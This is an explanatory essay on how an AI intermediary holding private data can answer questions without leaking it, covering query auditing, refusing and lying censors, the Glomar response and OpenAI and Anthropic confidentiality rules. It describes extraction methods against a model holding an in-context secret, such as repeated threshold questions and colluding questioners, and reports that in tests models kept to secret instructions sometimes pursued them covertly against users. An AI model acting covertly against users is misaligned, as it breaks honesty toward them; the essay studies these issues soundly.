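# How an AI acting as a trusted intermediary over private data should answer questions

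## What the intermediary does and how an answer can leak

An AI intermediary reads private data that its owner will not show to others and answers other people's questions about it. The data owner is the person or organization whose data the intermediary holds, and the questioner is someone who asks about the data but has no right to see it. People have long paid auditors, mediators and escrow agents to do similar work. More recently, researchers have proposed giving the job to a large language model.

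An intermediary that never replied would protect the data perfectly but be useless. The questioner learns something from every useful reply, and the difficulty is keeping them from learning more than that.

### Alice, Bob and their salaries

Alice and Bob want to know which of them earns more, but neither will tell the other their salary. Each is both a data owner and a questioner. The simplest solution is for both to whisper their salaries to a discreet friend, who then names the higher earner. This works for any question the friend can understand, but the friend then knows both salaries and can't deliberately forget them.

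In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in *Protocols for Secure Computations* how two millionaires could use cryptography to compare their wealth without the friend, by exchanging messages only with each other. Suppose each has between one and ten million. Bob picks a large random number, encrypts it with a key that Alice has published, shifts the result by an amount that depends on his wealth, and sends it to her. Alice uses it to make ten candidates, one for each fortune Bob might have, and decrypts them all. One of the results is Bob's random number, but she can't tell which. She leaves the numbers up to her own wealth unchanged, adds one to each of the rest, and returns the list. (She also divides every number by a prime and keeps only the remainder, which stops Bob from encrypting the other entries himself to check them.) Bob looks at the entry for his own fortune. If it still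 matches his random number, Alice has at least as much as he does. If it has gone up by one, he is richer. He learns nothing from the other nine entries because he never knew their original values.

No outsider ever learns either person's wealth, so none has to forget it. But the amount of data exchanged in this version grows in proportion to the range of possible values, and Yao's more general method needs the question written as a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations. "Who earns more?" can be written that way, but many questions can't. *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, a March 2025 blog post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, gives two examples: which of two novel manuscripts has more sex scenes, and which of two business plans is the riskier investment.

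For these cases, Schneier suggests that Alice and Bob choose a model they both trust, feed it the data, take the answer and delete the model. They can test it in their own laboratory beforehand as often as they like. Unlike with the discreet friend, they could audit how the model processed the data and erase what it retained. Schneier was discussing *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), and called its proposal "still mostly science fiction". Eighteen months later, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) described a working prototype in protected hardware, with extra defences because a sealed model's outputs can still reveal its inputs.

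One reader of the blog objected that a trivial program could compare two incomes, print the result and delete them, without AI. That is right, and Shumailov and colleagues themselves call the millionaires' problem an unlikely use for their scheme. A language model is useful only when answering the question requires reading and judgement, but it is also hardest then to say in advance what a proper answer would contain. Another reader asked how anyone would know that the data had been deleted, and whether the model's makers had left themselves a back door. That objection applies equally to salaries, manuscripts and business plans.

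### A lawyer for one's files

Schneier's model exists for only one job. The year before, Gooen (2024), in *LLM-Secured Systems*, described a longer-lived intermediary that holds a person's files, takes in new ones as they arrive, and handles requests from anyone who asks. Gooen first imagines the file-storage company Dropbox assigning each customer a private lawyer. When a cousin asks for photographs, the lawyer picks out those the customer would be happy to share. When a court case turns on whether the customer was in Hawaii on a certain date, the lawyer finds the least evidence that proves it. Such a lawyer would cost too much for most people, so Gooen replaces the lawyer with a language model, which would be cheap and fast. Its owner could monitor it around the clock and erase its memory at any time.

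The proposed system is practical enough to build. An openly available model runs on the owner's server with a searchable store of emails, photographs and documents. Questioners log in and type requests. The model compares each request with examples of what the owner has been willing to share, emails the owner when it is unsure, and logs every exchange. Gooen judged in 2024 that language models failed too often, and were too opaque, to handle sensitive data in most applications. The proposal therefore relies on low-stakes uses and extra layers of protection, such as a daily cap on how much the model may write to any one person.

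### Where the model keeps the secret

A language model "holds" data when someone has put the data into its context window, which is all the text the model can draw on while it writes a reply, including the reply so far. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares this to a working memory, as distinct from the far larger body of text from which the model learned. Developers measure the window's size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For one current model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several long novels. Part of the window usually goes to the system prompt, which is text that whoever deploys the model places ahead of the conversation. It contains standing instructions and sometimes data, and the user normally does not see it.

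Bob's salary, the instruction to keep it quiet and Alice's question are all in the same text. Nothing stores the salary separately, so every word of the reply can depend on all of that text. Private information in that position is an in-context secret.

The model does not learn from the conversation as it goes. The software around it stores the exchange and sends the earlier messages again with each new one. When a model seems to remember Bob's salary from last week, a file somewhere contains the salary, and anyone who wants the model to forget has to deal with that file. (A company may also train later models on stored conversations, but it needs the stored conversations to do so.)

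### What counts as a leak

A leak is anything the questioner can infer about the data beyond what the permitted answer implies. If Alice earns $60,000 and learns that Bob earns more, she can infer that he earns more than $60,000. This is not a leak, because it follows from the answer they agreed to share.

Yao used probabilities to make the idea exact. Let *i* be Alice's number and *j* Bob's, and suppose Alice initially considers every value of *j* equally likely. Let *f*(*i*, *j*) be the agreed question and *v* its answer, and let *G* be the set of values of *j* for which *f*(*i*, *j*) = *v*. If the exchange was private, Alice should then assign each value in *G* a probability very close to 1/|*G*| and every other value zero, even after a reasonable amount of further calculation. With whole-dollar salaries up to 100,000, *G* contains the 40,000 figures from 60,001 upwards. The exchange leaked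 information if anything in it makes Alice think $95,000 is a better guess than $61,000.

In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers give a version for computer programs that is easier to check. If an outsider cannot use public information to distinguish two sets of private data, and both sets give the same permitted answer, then the outsider should see no difference when the program runs on one or the other. Say a program may publish the average pay of two employees, who earn 2 and 3. Swapping their pay leaves the average at 2.5, so everything else the outsider sees must stay the same too. Now suppose the program first overwrites both salaries with the first employee's and then takes the average. It still publishes "the average", as its permission allows, but the figure is now the first employee's exact pay, which is 2 before the swap and 3 after it, so the program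 fails the test.

### Four channels

The obvious way for an answer to leak private data is through its content. When asked whether Alice or Bob earns more, a helpful model may reply that Bob does, by about $12,000, and Alice can then estimate his salary from her own.

Wording and length are harder to control. "Bob, comfortably" and "Bob, though only just" both name the right person, but they also narrow down the salary. Replies can leak information even without such adverbs. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that the length, formatting and style of replies vary with an in-context secret even when the model correctly refuses to state it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, had models write stories while keeping a word secret. A second model could match the word to the story up to 79% of the time, compared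 with 50% by guessing. One remedy is to allow only a fixed set of replies. Shumailov and colleagues let their model answer the millionaires with only "first" or "second". This prevents style from varying, but it also rules out any question whose answer needs a sentence.

Refusing to answer can also leak information. If an intermediary says "no criminal record" about most people and declines to comment on the rest, the questioner can infer who has one. Gooen imagines intermediaries that confirm a suspect was away from a crime scene without revealing where the suspect was, but notes that once everyone but the murderer has proved their innocence, the murderer stands out, even if the murderer's own intermediary has answered nothing.

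The last channel is the records kept after a conversation ends. Logs, stored transcripts and memory files can reach people who took no part in the conversation. Fairoze and colleagues note that always-on assistants keep credentials and personal identifiers in memory files that become part of the model's context, so a secret from one session can be in the context during a conversation with somebody else. Not every customer can count on a provider keeping no such records. In September 2026 OpenAI offered "zero data retention" with its newest model to eligible API customers, subject to approval.

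### Seventeen polite answers

An intermediary can avoid every careless word and still give everything away. Suppose it holds one salary, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100,000, and will answer only questions of the form "is the salary above X?" It replies truthfully with a bare yes or no, never refuses, and keeps no record. The salary is $61,350. A questioner who always asks about the middle of the remaining range begins like this:

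| Is the salary above | Answer | Figures still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000? | yes | 50,000 |
| 75,000? | no | 25,000 |
| 62,500? | no | 12,500 |
| 56,250? | yes | 6,250 |
| 59,375? | yes | 3,125 |

After ten questions, at most 98 of the 100,000 possible figures remain, and after seventeen only one does. In general, *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Since 2¹⁶ is 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072, seventeen is the smallest number of questions that can guarantee finding the exact figure.

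Stronger cryptography does not prevent this leak. In *McFIL*, Zinkus, Cao and Green (2023) gave a software tool only a description of the millionaires' comparison. The tool generated this halving strategy on its own and recovered the other player's salary in a number of runs that grows only with the logarithm of the range. The protocol remained secure throughout, since each run revealed only the single bit it was meant to reveal. Zinkus and colleagues call this functionality-inherent leakage, and note that it requires only a system that allows repeated attempts, or several questioners who work together.

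Whether the seventeen answers are a leak depends on what the owner meant to permit. If a tenant lets a landlord learn only whether the salary is above $60,000, every answer after that one is a leak. A tenant who allows questions about any threshold, any number of times, has permitted the landlord to learn the salary itself, probably without realizing it. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a similar case in which a shop's program may check whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough to pay for an item. A dishonest version keeps changing the price and extracts the balance bit by bit. Their definition rejects this version because the permission covers only a comparison with the original price.

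Simple caps on output work poorly against this kind of leak. Gooen mentions a cap of 20 lines per person per day, which still allows seventeen one-word answers. Gooen also suggests that the model look up its past dealings with a person before replying. That helps against one person who spreads questions out over time, but much less against two people who share their answers.

### Two requirements

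An intermediary therefore needs both narrow disclosure and non-retention. Narrow disclosure means releasing only what the permitted question needs, across all the answers and refusals taken together. Non-retention means keeping no usable trace of the data once the session is over. Schneier and Gooen both count auditing and erasure among the advantages of an AI intermediary, but neither says much about how hard the two are to combine. To stop before the seventeenth question, an intermediary has to remember the first sixteen. And if it keeps a log of all seventeen for an auditor to check, anyone who reads the log can work out the salary.

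For each requirement, an owner needs to know how it is specified, how it is built into the system, and how anyone can verify it. A specification may be a formula, as in differential privacy, which limits how far one person's data can change the probability of any output. It may also be a social norm, as in contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the setting the information came from. To implement a requirement, builders can use an instruction in the system prompt, training, a filter on the replies, or a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Alice and Bob can verify how a model tends to answer by testing it many times, but to learn whether last Tuesday's copy of their salaries still exists, they need evidence about a machine that may belong to somebody else.

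## A salary database that refuses dangerous questions

The seventeen questions about one salary worked because the intermediary answered all of them. It could instead refuse any question whose answer would expose someone, but a refusal can expose someone too. Designers of statistical databases, which give out totals and averages but keep individual records private, tried such refusals for decades and found this problem.

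*Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, 1983) compares several criteria for deciding when a database should refuse to answer. It works out which are safe against a questioner who doesn't know what the database is keeping secret, and proves that one criterion is safe against a questioner who does.

That knowledge makes a large difference. When a database confirms clean criminal records but declines to comment on the others, a questioner who doesn't know the policy could put the silence down to anything, but one who does know it can tell who has a record. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, call this a meta inference. The cure for yes-or-no questions is to refuse whenever either answer would reveal a secret, even if the true answer is harmless, so the database has to stay silent about people with clean records as well. (It could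 also lie, but Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, found that when the questioner doesn't know what is secret, refusing protects the same secrets and can give more useful answers.)

### Totals that can be subtracted

In a salary database, dangerous questions are often harder to spot because the harm comes from combining answers. One of the first rules for refusing questions was based only on how many records a question covered. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) illustrates this rule with a table of eight sales commissions. The database refuses any question that covers fewer than two records, so nobody can ask directly for Alice's domestic commission in the first quarter. It also refuses questions that cover nearly the whole table, since subtracting the answer from the grand total would reveal the total for the few records left out.

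The rule fails against two ordinary questions. The total of all domestic commissions for the first quarter is 2,500, and the total for everyone except Alice is 1,700. The rule allows both questions because each covers enough records, but the difference, 800, is Alice's commission.

Researchers call such a sequence of questions a tracker. Deng also shows a general tracker that works on any record in the table. The questioner first asks for the total for Mary and Jim (3,500) and the total for everyone else (3,000), which add up to 6,500. The questioner then asks for each total again with Alice's record included. Mary and Jim's total rises to 4,300, but the other total stays at 3,000 because it already included Alice. The new totals add up to 7,300, and the excess over 6,500 is again 800. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), a review of the field, trackers are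 feasible and take little effort to build for any group of records.

A database therefore has to judge each question together with the ones before it. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) describes the problem using two sets of facts, those the user must not learn and those the user already knows. Every answer adds to the second set. Checking a question against what the user already knows is called query auditing, and the program that does it is the auditor.

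One early auditor, Audit Expert, treats each answered total as an equation in the unknown salaries. It refuses a new question if answering it would let someone solve for a single salary. For *n* salaries, it keeps at most *n* independent equations, and checking a new one takes time proportional to *n*². If salaries could be any number, whether the equations reveal one depends only on whose salaries went into each total. Audit Expert can therefore decide without using the amounts, so its refusals reveal nothing about them.

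This no longer works once the data has known limits. If someone asks how many of Alice and Bob received a bonus, an answer of one doesn't reveal which of them did, but an answer of zero or two reveals whether each of them did. Any count of this kind might expose people, so an auditor that assumes the worst has to refuse them all. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, concludes that the auditor should therefore consider the actual values in the database. It could then answer when the count is one and refuse otherwise, but the questioner would learn from a refusal that Alice and Bob either both got a bonus or both missed out.

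### Three salaries that add up to 15

The computer scientist Kobbi Nissim devised an example in which a refusal reveals every salary. Three employees have salaries measured in units of $10,000. A questioner asks for the total, and the auditor allows the answer, 15. The questioner then asks for the highest salary. The auditor looks at the data, sees that the answer would expose somebody's salary, and refuses.

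The questioner now works out what could have caused the refusal. Three numbers that add up to 15 can't all be below 5, so the highest is at least 5. If it were more than 5, say 6, any of the three employees could be the one who earns 6, so nobody's salary would be certain and the auditor would have answered. The highest salary must therefore be exactly 5, and the total reaches 15 only if all three earn 5. The refusal reveals that each employee earns $50,000, just as an answer would have.

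Refusals can also reveal salaries when the questioner asks only for maximums. In another of Deng's examples, the highest of four salaries is 10, and the questioner asks for the highest of the first three. The auditor refuses only if the answer is below 10, since that would show that the fourth employee earns 10, so the refusal itself reveals that salary. If the auditor answers, the questioner drops another employee and asks about the remaining two. When the four salaries are all different and in random order, the refusal comes at the first of these follow-up questions a quarter of the time and at the second another quarter. A questioner who goes through a whole company in groups of four can therefore expect to learn who earns the top salary in half of the groups, which reveals the salary of one employee in eight.

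A refusal can also lead to a breach later, when the questioner combines it with an answer. In Nissim's second example, which Shmatikov works through, every salary lies between 0 and 100 (in thousands of dollars, say), and a breach occurs if the questioner can place one within a band of width 1. The questioner asks for the sum of the first two salaries, and the auditor refuses. Any sum between 1 and 199 would have left a range wider than 1 for each salary, so the questioner can infer that the sum is at most 1 or at least 199. Either both salaries are between 0 and 1, or both are between 99 and 100. The questioner then asks for the sum of the second and third salaries. The sum is 50, which looks harmless on its own, so the auditor gives it. But the second salary can't be 99 or more if it is part of a sum of 50. The first and second salaries must therefore be between 0 and 1, and the third between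 49 and 50, so all three have been breached.

The auditor could have avoided the second step by tracking what its own refusal had revealed. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes such a method, which works out everything each refusal leaks and uses it in later decisions. Tracking alone would not have protected the three employees who earn 5, because the refusal itself revealed their salaries.

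### An auditor that never looks at the answer

In *Denials leak information* (2013), the journal version of a paper they first presented in 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim traced these failures to the use of offline auditing methods on new questions. Those methods worked well for their original purpose, which was to check a finished list of questions and true answers for a breach. When the same check is run just before each new answer, it uses the true answer to the new question, which the questioner hasn't seen, so its outcome carries information about that answer.

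Their remedy was the simulatable auditor, which decides whether to answer each new question. It may base that decision only on the new question, the earlier questions and the replies to them, and general assumptions about how salaries are distributed that the questioner could also know. It may not use the true answer to the new question, or anything else in the database that earlier replies haven't disclosed.

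The questioner also has all of this information. They could run a copy of the auditor (the "simulator" that gives the idea its name) and know before asking whether the real one would refuse. They learn nothing from a refusal they could have predicted. Let *h* be the history of questions and replies and *x* a possible set of salaries. For a given *h* and a given new question, the auditor refuses with the same probability whatever *x* is. By Bayes' rule, Pr(*x* | *h*, refusal) = Pr(*x* | *h*), so the refusal doesn't change the questioner's beliefs about the salaries.

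That makes the refusals safe but not necessarily the answers, since an auditor that answered every question would also be simulatable. To make the answers safe as well, the auditor works out the answer to the new question for every set of salaries that fits the history, and refuses if any of those answers would expose someone. The real salaries are one of those sets, so any answer it gives is harmless. After giving a total of 15, it will refuse to name the highest salary whether the salaries are 5, 5 and 5 or 4, 5 and 6.

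The old auditor would still leak information about salaries if it also refused some harmless questions at random, a less drastic fix meant to stop anyone from being sure what a refusal means. If salaries are whole numbers from zero upwards, there are 136 ways for three of them to add up to 15, and 5, 5, 5 is one. Suppose all 136 are equally likely, and the auditor refuses in the dangerous case and in a random tenth of the harmless ones. A single refusal then raises the probability of 5, 5, 5 from under 1% to about 7%. If the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time, the questioner can ask again, and the probability rises to about 88% after three straight refusals and about 99% after four.

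The auditor could remember its random refusals and repeat them, but then it would have to recognize every disguised version of the same question. For example, a questioner on the payroll who earns 1 could add their own salary to the three and ask for the highest of the four, which must have the same answer. A refusal provides no evidence only if it is equally likely in the harmless and dangerous cases. Since the auditor always refuses in the dangerous case, it has to refuse in all the harmless ones too.

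### The price in harmless questions

In that example, the simulatable auditor refuses needlessly in 135 of 136 cases. With the four salaries whose maximum is 10, it must always refuse to answer the question about the first three, even though the answer would be harmless three times out of four. If it takes into account that salaries can't be negative, then strictly speaking it should refuse even the first total, because a total of zero would reveal that all three employees earn nothing.

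How bad this is in practice depends on the questions and on what the owner counts as a breach. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor handling questions about totals needs to refuse few of them if the database is large. That result uses the older definition of a breach, in which the questioner learns a salary exactly. Under that definition, the auditor can let someone narrow Bob's pay down to two neighbouring dollar figures.

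Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore added a probabilistic definition. It starts from an assumed distribution of salaries and divides the range into narrow bands. For every person and every band, the answers may only slightly change the probability that the person's salary lies in that band. If each of a hundred bands starts with a probability of 1%, the owner might tolerate anything between 0.8% and 1.25%, and count a larger shift as a breach. The definition also allows a small total chance of a breach over a fixed number of questions.

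The auditor applies this definition by randomly drawing many imaginary databases that fit the history and computing the answer each would give. It refuses if more than a tiny share of those answers would cause a breach. It doesn't use the real data to decide. Because the auditor can now ignore very unlikely breaches, the possibility that everyone earns nothing no longer forces it to refuse every total. In other respects the definition is much stricter. It still forbids releasing the sum of two salaries between 0 and 100, since a sum of 50 would rule out the upper half of the range for both people. The auditor can release the total for a thousand people because it barely changes the probabilities for any one person's salary.

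The auditor can fail if the distribution it assumes doesn't match what the questioner already knows. A manager who knows 999 of those thousand salaries can work out the last one from the total, but an auditor that assumed the questioner knew none of them would not detect the risk. *The future of statistical disclosure control* adds that refusing questions in general requires a lot of computation to keep track of past questions, and that users can collude to get around the limits. The main alternative it describes is adding random noise to the data or the answers.

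### A gate in front of a language model

Kenthapadi and colleagues proved their results for databases of numbers, and applying them to language models is an inference. Suppose a model has the three salaries in its context window and is told to answer any question that doesn't expose an individual's pay. It has already given the total. If someone then asks for the highest salary, a sensible model will answer if the salaries are 4, 5 and 6. It will decline if they are 5, 5 and 5, because a total of 15 and a maximum of 5 would reveal all three. But the refusal reveals them too, as it does with the auditor in Nissim's example, so a model that is better at detecting dangerous answers will leak more reliably.

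A model that reads the data before deciding whether to refuse is therefore not simulatable. It may happen to refuse the same questions whatever the salaries are, but nothing in how it works guarantees this, and an outsider can't predict its refusals from the conversation alone.

A gate placed in front of the model can be simulatable. The gate is a separate program, or a second model, that receives the new question and the record of earlier questions and replies, but never the salaries. It either passes the question to the model that holds the data or returns a fixed refusal. The wording is fixed because a refusal written by the model with the data could vary with what it had read. That model must also answer every question it receives, since its own refusals would again depend on the salaries. A filter that reads the model's draft reply and blocks it if it contains too much cannot replace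 the gate, because it decides by looking at the true answer, as the old auditors did.

The data can still influence the gate indirectly. If an owner sees Bob's unusually large bonus and then adds a rule against questions about it, the rule depends on the data, and so does every refusal it causes. Collusion is a harder problem, because to guard against two questioners pooling their answers, the gate has to keep one history for both of them. It may then refuse Alice because of a reply that only Carol has seen. Alice could not have predicted that refusal, so she may learn something from it.

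Even a perfect gate of this kind guarantees only that the refusals are uninformative. To make the answers safe, it has to account for every reply the hidden data could produce. Audit Expert could do this for totals by solving equations. If the question is which of two business plans is the riskier investment, there are no equations to solve, and a gate could provide the same certainty only by restricting the questioner to a short list of questions and the model to a short list of replies.

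## A patient database that may refuse, lie or neither confirm nor deny

A gate can only pass a question on or refuse it, whereas a database could also protect a secret by giving a false answer. Computer scientists have worked out when each kind of reply is safe. Their method, controlled query evaluation, determines for each question whether the database gives the true answer, a false one or none. Joachim Biskup of the University of Dortmund developed much of it with colleagues.

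Biskup and Weibert use the example of a database with medical details about job applicants. The employer is allowed to know if Bob doesn't have cancer, but must not find out if he does, because that could keep him from getting the job.

### A censor with a list of secrets

The data owner lists secrets as sentences, such as "Bob has cancer". As in query auditing, the system also keeps a log of what the employer presumably knows. Before each reply, a program called the censor adds each possible answer to the log in turn and checks whether a secret would follow. If so, the censor can change or withhold the answer.

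This check can fail if the log is incomplete. If the Tuesday clinic treats only cancer patients and the log omits that fact, the censor will let the database confirm Bob's Tuesday appointment, which reveals that he has cancer to anyone who knows what the clinic treats.

*Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) defines safety as follows. For any database, any secret on the list and any series of questions, there must be another possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have produced the same replies. The employer can't tell the two databases apart, and so can never rule out that Bob is free of cancer. Biskup and Tadros, in *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation*, describe the same requirement as keeping a possibility open. If Bob's cancer is confidential, it must remain possible, as far as the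 employer can tell, that he doesn't have cancer.

### Does Bob have cancer?

A censor that refuses only when the true answer is yes fails the standard for the same reason as the database of criminal records. Its refusal would reveal that Bob is ill, so it must also refuse when he is healthy.

Medical records also have gaps, so a third possible answer is "not recorded". Biskup and Weibert show that the censor can refuse when the answer is yes or no, and say so when the record is blank. Or it can refuse when the answer is yes or the record is blank, and truthfully say "no" about everyone else. Both versions meet the standard, since a refusal never proves that the answer is yes.

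The second version can protect people very badly, even though it looks much more useful. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 have cancer, 975 do not and 5 have no entry. In the first version, the employer gets 995 refusals, and about 2% of them concern someone with cancer, the same share as among all applicants. In the second, the employer gets only 25 refusals, and 20 of them concern someone with cancer, so a refusal raises the probability that an applicant has cancer from 2% to 80%.

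The standard allows this because it requires only that an innocent explanation be possible, however unlikely. The second version would fail the probabilistic definition that Kenthapadi and colleagues gave for salary databases.

### Four questions, two censors

Even a safe refusal shows the employer that the system is withholding something. A lying censor avoids this by giving a false answer that looks like any other answer.

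Suppose the records are complete and cover only AIDS, cancer and influenza. AIDS and cancer are on the list of secrets. Bob has cancer but not AIDS or influenza. The employer knows that "ill" means having at least one of the three diseases, and asks four questions.

| Question | Truth | Refusing censor | Lying censor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Bob have cancer? | yes | refuses | "no" |
| Is Bob ill? | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
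| Does Bob have AIDS? | no | refuses | "no" |
| Does Bob have influenza? | no | "no" | "yes" |

The lying censor gives one false answer and then two true ones, which together imply that Bob has influenza. A truthful "no" to the last question would contradict those answers and expose the lie, so the censor has to lie again and say that he has it. This meets the standard, because the censor would have given the same four replies about a man who had only influenza. But anyone who relied on them to treat Bob would treat him for the wrong disease. Biskup and Weibert make a similar point in favour of refusal, noting that doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication.

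The refusing censor never gives a false answer, but its second and fourth answers together reveal that Bob has AIDS or cancer. This also meets the standard, since each secret might still be untrue on its own. However, an employer who wants healthy staff won't care which of the two diseases Bob has. To prevent this disclosure, the owner has to list "Bob has AIDS or cancer" as a separate secret. The censor will then refuse the fourth question too.

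### When every answer is harmful

A lying censor can't leave that decision to the owner. Suppose only the two separate diseases are on the list, and the employer first asks whether Bob has AIDS or cancer. The censor truthfully answers "yes" because that doesn't reveal which. The employer then asks whether Bob has AIDS. Answering "no" would let the employer infer that Bob has cancer, while answering "yes" would be false but still attribute a listed disease to him, which the censor must prevent.

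Biskup and Weibert call this a "hopeless situation". If the records have gaps, the database may be able to answer "not recorded" instead, but that answer can also be harmful. An employer who knows that the clinic blanks out results only for cancer patients would learn from it that the patient has cancer.

One solution is to make the lying censor treat any statement that joins secrets with "or" as a secret too, so that it denies from the start that Bob has AIDS or cancer. The other is a combined censor, which tells the truth when that is harmless, lies when only the truth is harmful, and refuses when both are harmful. Whether both are harmful depends on the list and the log, not on Bob's record. An employer who knew the list and the log could have predicted the refusal, so the refusal is simulatable and reveals nothing about the record.

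Biskup and Bonatti (2002), in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, compared refusal, lying and a combination of the two in one framework. Refusal does better when the owner is willing to reveal that at least one of several secrets is true. For example, a refusing censor can confirm that Bob has AIDS or cancer without revealing which, while a censor that only lies must deny it. Lying does better when the truth is harmless, since the database can tell the employer that a healthy applicant doesn't have cancer. A refusing censor must withhold that answer to protect the applicants who do. Biskup and Bonatti later proved that a combined censor is safe and can be more cooperative than either method alone.

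That comparison makes lying look somewhat better than it is. An employer who knows how the lying censor works knows that every applicant gets a "no" to the cancer question, and so learns no more from a true "no" about a healthy applicant than from a refusal. The same holds for the four questions above. Once "AIDS or cancer" is on the refusing censor's list, an employer who understands the rules learns only that Bob is ill, whichever censor answers. The difference is that the lying censor leads an employer who doesn't know the rules to believe that Bob has influenza.

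It is hard to specify what the database should keep secret. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* describes a traditional rule that hides whether any patient has been admitted to a hospital department, which, taken literally, would require the hospital to conceal that it has patients. Newer rules can instead hide who the patients are, or disclose an admission only when the system can also disclose the patient's consent. In general, no known algorithm can check such rules in less than exponential time as the data grows, but rules that don't refer to each other in a circle can run as ordinary database queries.

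All of these censors need both the questions and the secrets to be written in a formal language. Like the salary auditors, they can't check an open question such as "Is there anything about Bob that should worry us?" The proofs therefore don't apply to free conversation, although the mistakes they expose can also occur there.

### The Glomar response

US government agencies have used a fixed refusal for about fifty years. In 1974 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used the ship *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist, Harriet Phillippi, later requested records of the agency's efforts to persuade news organizations not to report on the ship. She made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with certain exemptions. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records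 existed.

In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court did not rule out a reply that neither confirms nor denies that records exist, but required the CIA to justify it publicly in as much detail as possible. Lawyers now call this reply the Glomar response.

An agency that withholds records normally admits that it has them. The Glomar response is for cases in which that admission would itself reveal sensitive information. Law enforcement agencies, for example, use it when a stranger asks whether they have an investigative file on a named person, because revealing that a file exists can damage that person's reputation. Bob's case is similar.

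The Glomar response, "we can neither confirm nor deny", works only if the agency also gives it when it has no records. If officials write "we have no records" whenever that is true and give the Glomar response the rest of the time, they make the same mistake as the censor that refuses only when Bob has cancer. A requester could discover the pattern by asking about a few people who are unlikely to have files. The agency therefore has to choose which questions get the Glomar response before it looks for the records.

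An agency can meet the court's demand for a public explanation by explaining why it never discusses a certain kind of operation, without saying whether it carried one out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

A language model could use any of these replies, but its developer may not want it to lie. The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, tells them not to reveal privileged information, which includes system prompts and private content supplied by a developer or user, for example in files (OpenAI, 2025). Neither developers nor users can override this rule. If nobody has marked what is private, the model should lean towards treating the content as confidential. The model must not disclose privileged information even in paraphrase, or in any other form that would let someone reconstruct it.

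One of the Spec's examples closely resembles the question about Bob. The model has an instruction never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. "Yes" would reveal a confidential instruction and "no" would be a lie, so the approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that."

The Spec adds that a refusal should not in itself reveal anything about the confidential contents. The model therefore has to give the same reply whether or not a word is in its instructions. If it confirms that they don't mention "banana" but declines to discuss "delve", the user can infer that they mention "delve". The example covers only one question, so a model could learn to imitate it and still leak information by answering differently about other words.

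The October 2025 version also allows lying as a last resort, because some cleverly constructed prompts make even a refusal revealing. The model may then lie if strictly necessary to protect information that its instructions explicitly mark as confidential, or if the user is clearly trying in bad faith to extract those instructions. This is almost the reverse of the combined censor, which lies first and refuses only when no lie is safe.

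OpenAI has since described a stricter position. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), Jason Wolfe, one of the document's main writers, said the company had removed most of the exceptions to honesty, and honesty was now "definitely above confidentiality". He explained that strong secrecy rules had an unintended effect in controlled tests, where models that had to follow a developer's instructions and keep them secret sometimes pursued those instructions covertly, against what the user wanted.

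Wolfe's statement covered most of the exceptions, but not all. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published on the same day, describes truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override. That leaves some doubt about what a model should do if a developer directly orders it to deny something. OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention confidentiality.

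Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the equivalent rules for the company's general-access models, though they don't fully fit some of its specialized models. It is stricter about lying. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, including through white lies or true statements chosen to create a false impression. Claude may still decline to share information, including its system prompt, without saying why. But it should tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere.

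Both companies' rules allow a model holding Bob's file to say that it won't discuss his health. Anthropic's rules don't allow it to say that he is well, or to imply it with a technically true reply such as "he hasn't reported any symptoms this week." OpenAI's October 2025 text could conceivably have allowed a false denial if the clinic had marked the file confidential and every other reply, including a refusal, would have exposed him.

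A model can usually avoid having to lie. Biskup and Weibert proved that their censor, which refuses some questions but never lies, is safe. A refusal becomes revealing when it stands out from earlier answers. Suppose a model has truthfully told an employer that thirty applicants don't have cancer, and the employer then asks about Bob, who does. Refusing now would suggest that Bob has cancer, so only a lie can protect him. If the model had refused to answer from the first applicant onward, it could give the same refusal about Bob. The owner of an intermediary that must be honest therefore has to decide what it won't discuss before anyone asks the first question.

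Models may not always follow such rules. In tests covering the whole Model Spec, OpenAI measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures don't measure how often a model protects a secret, but a clinic would need far more than 89% reliability.

### What an honest non-answer costs

Whether a fixed non-answer is honest depends on its wording. "I don't know whether Bob has cancer" is a lie if the file is in the model's context window. "I can't help with that" is acceptable but uninformative. "I never say whether an applicant has cancer, whatever the file shows" is true for every applicant, and the employer can tell from it not to infer anything about Bob.

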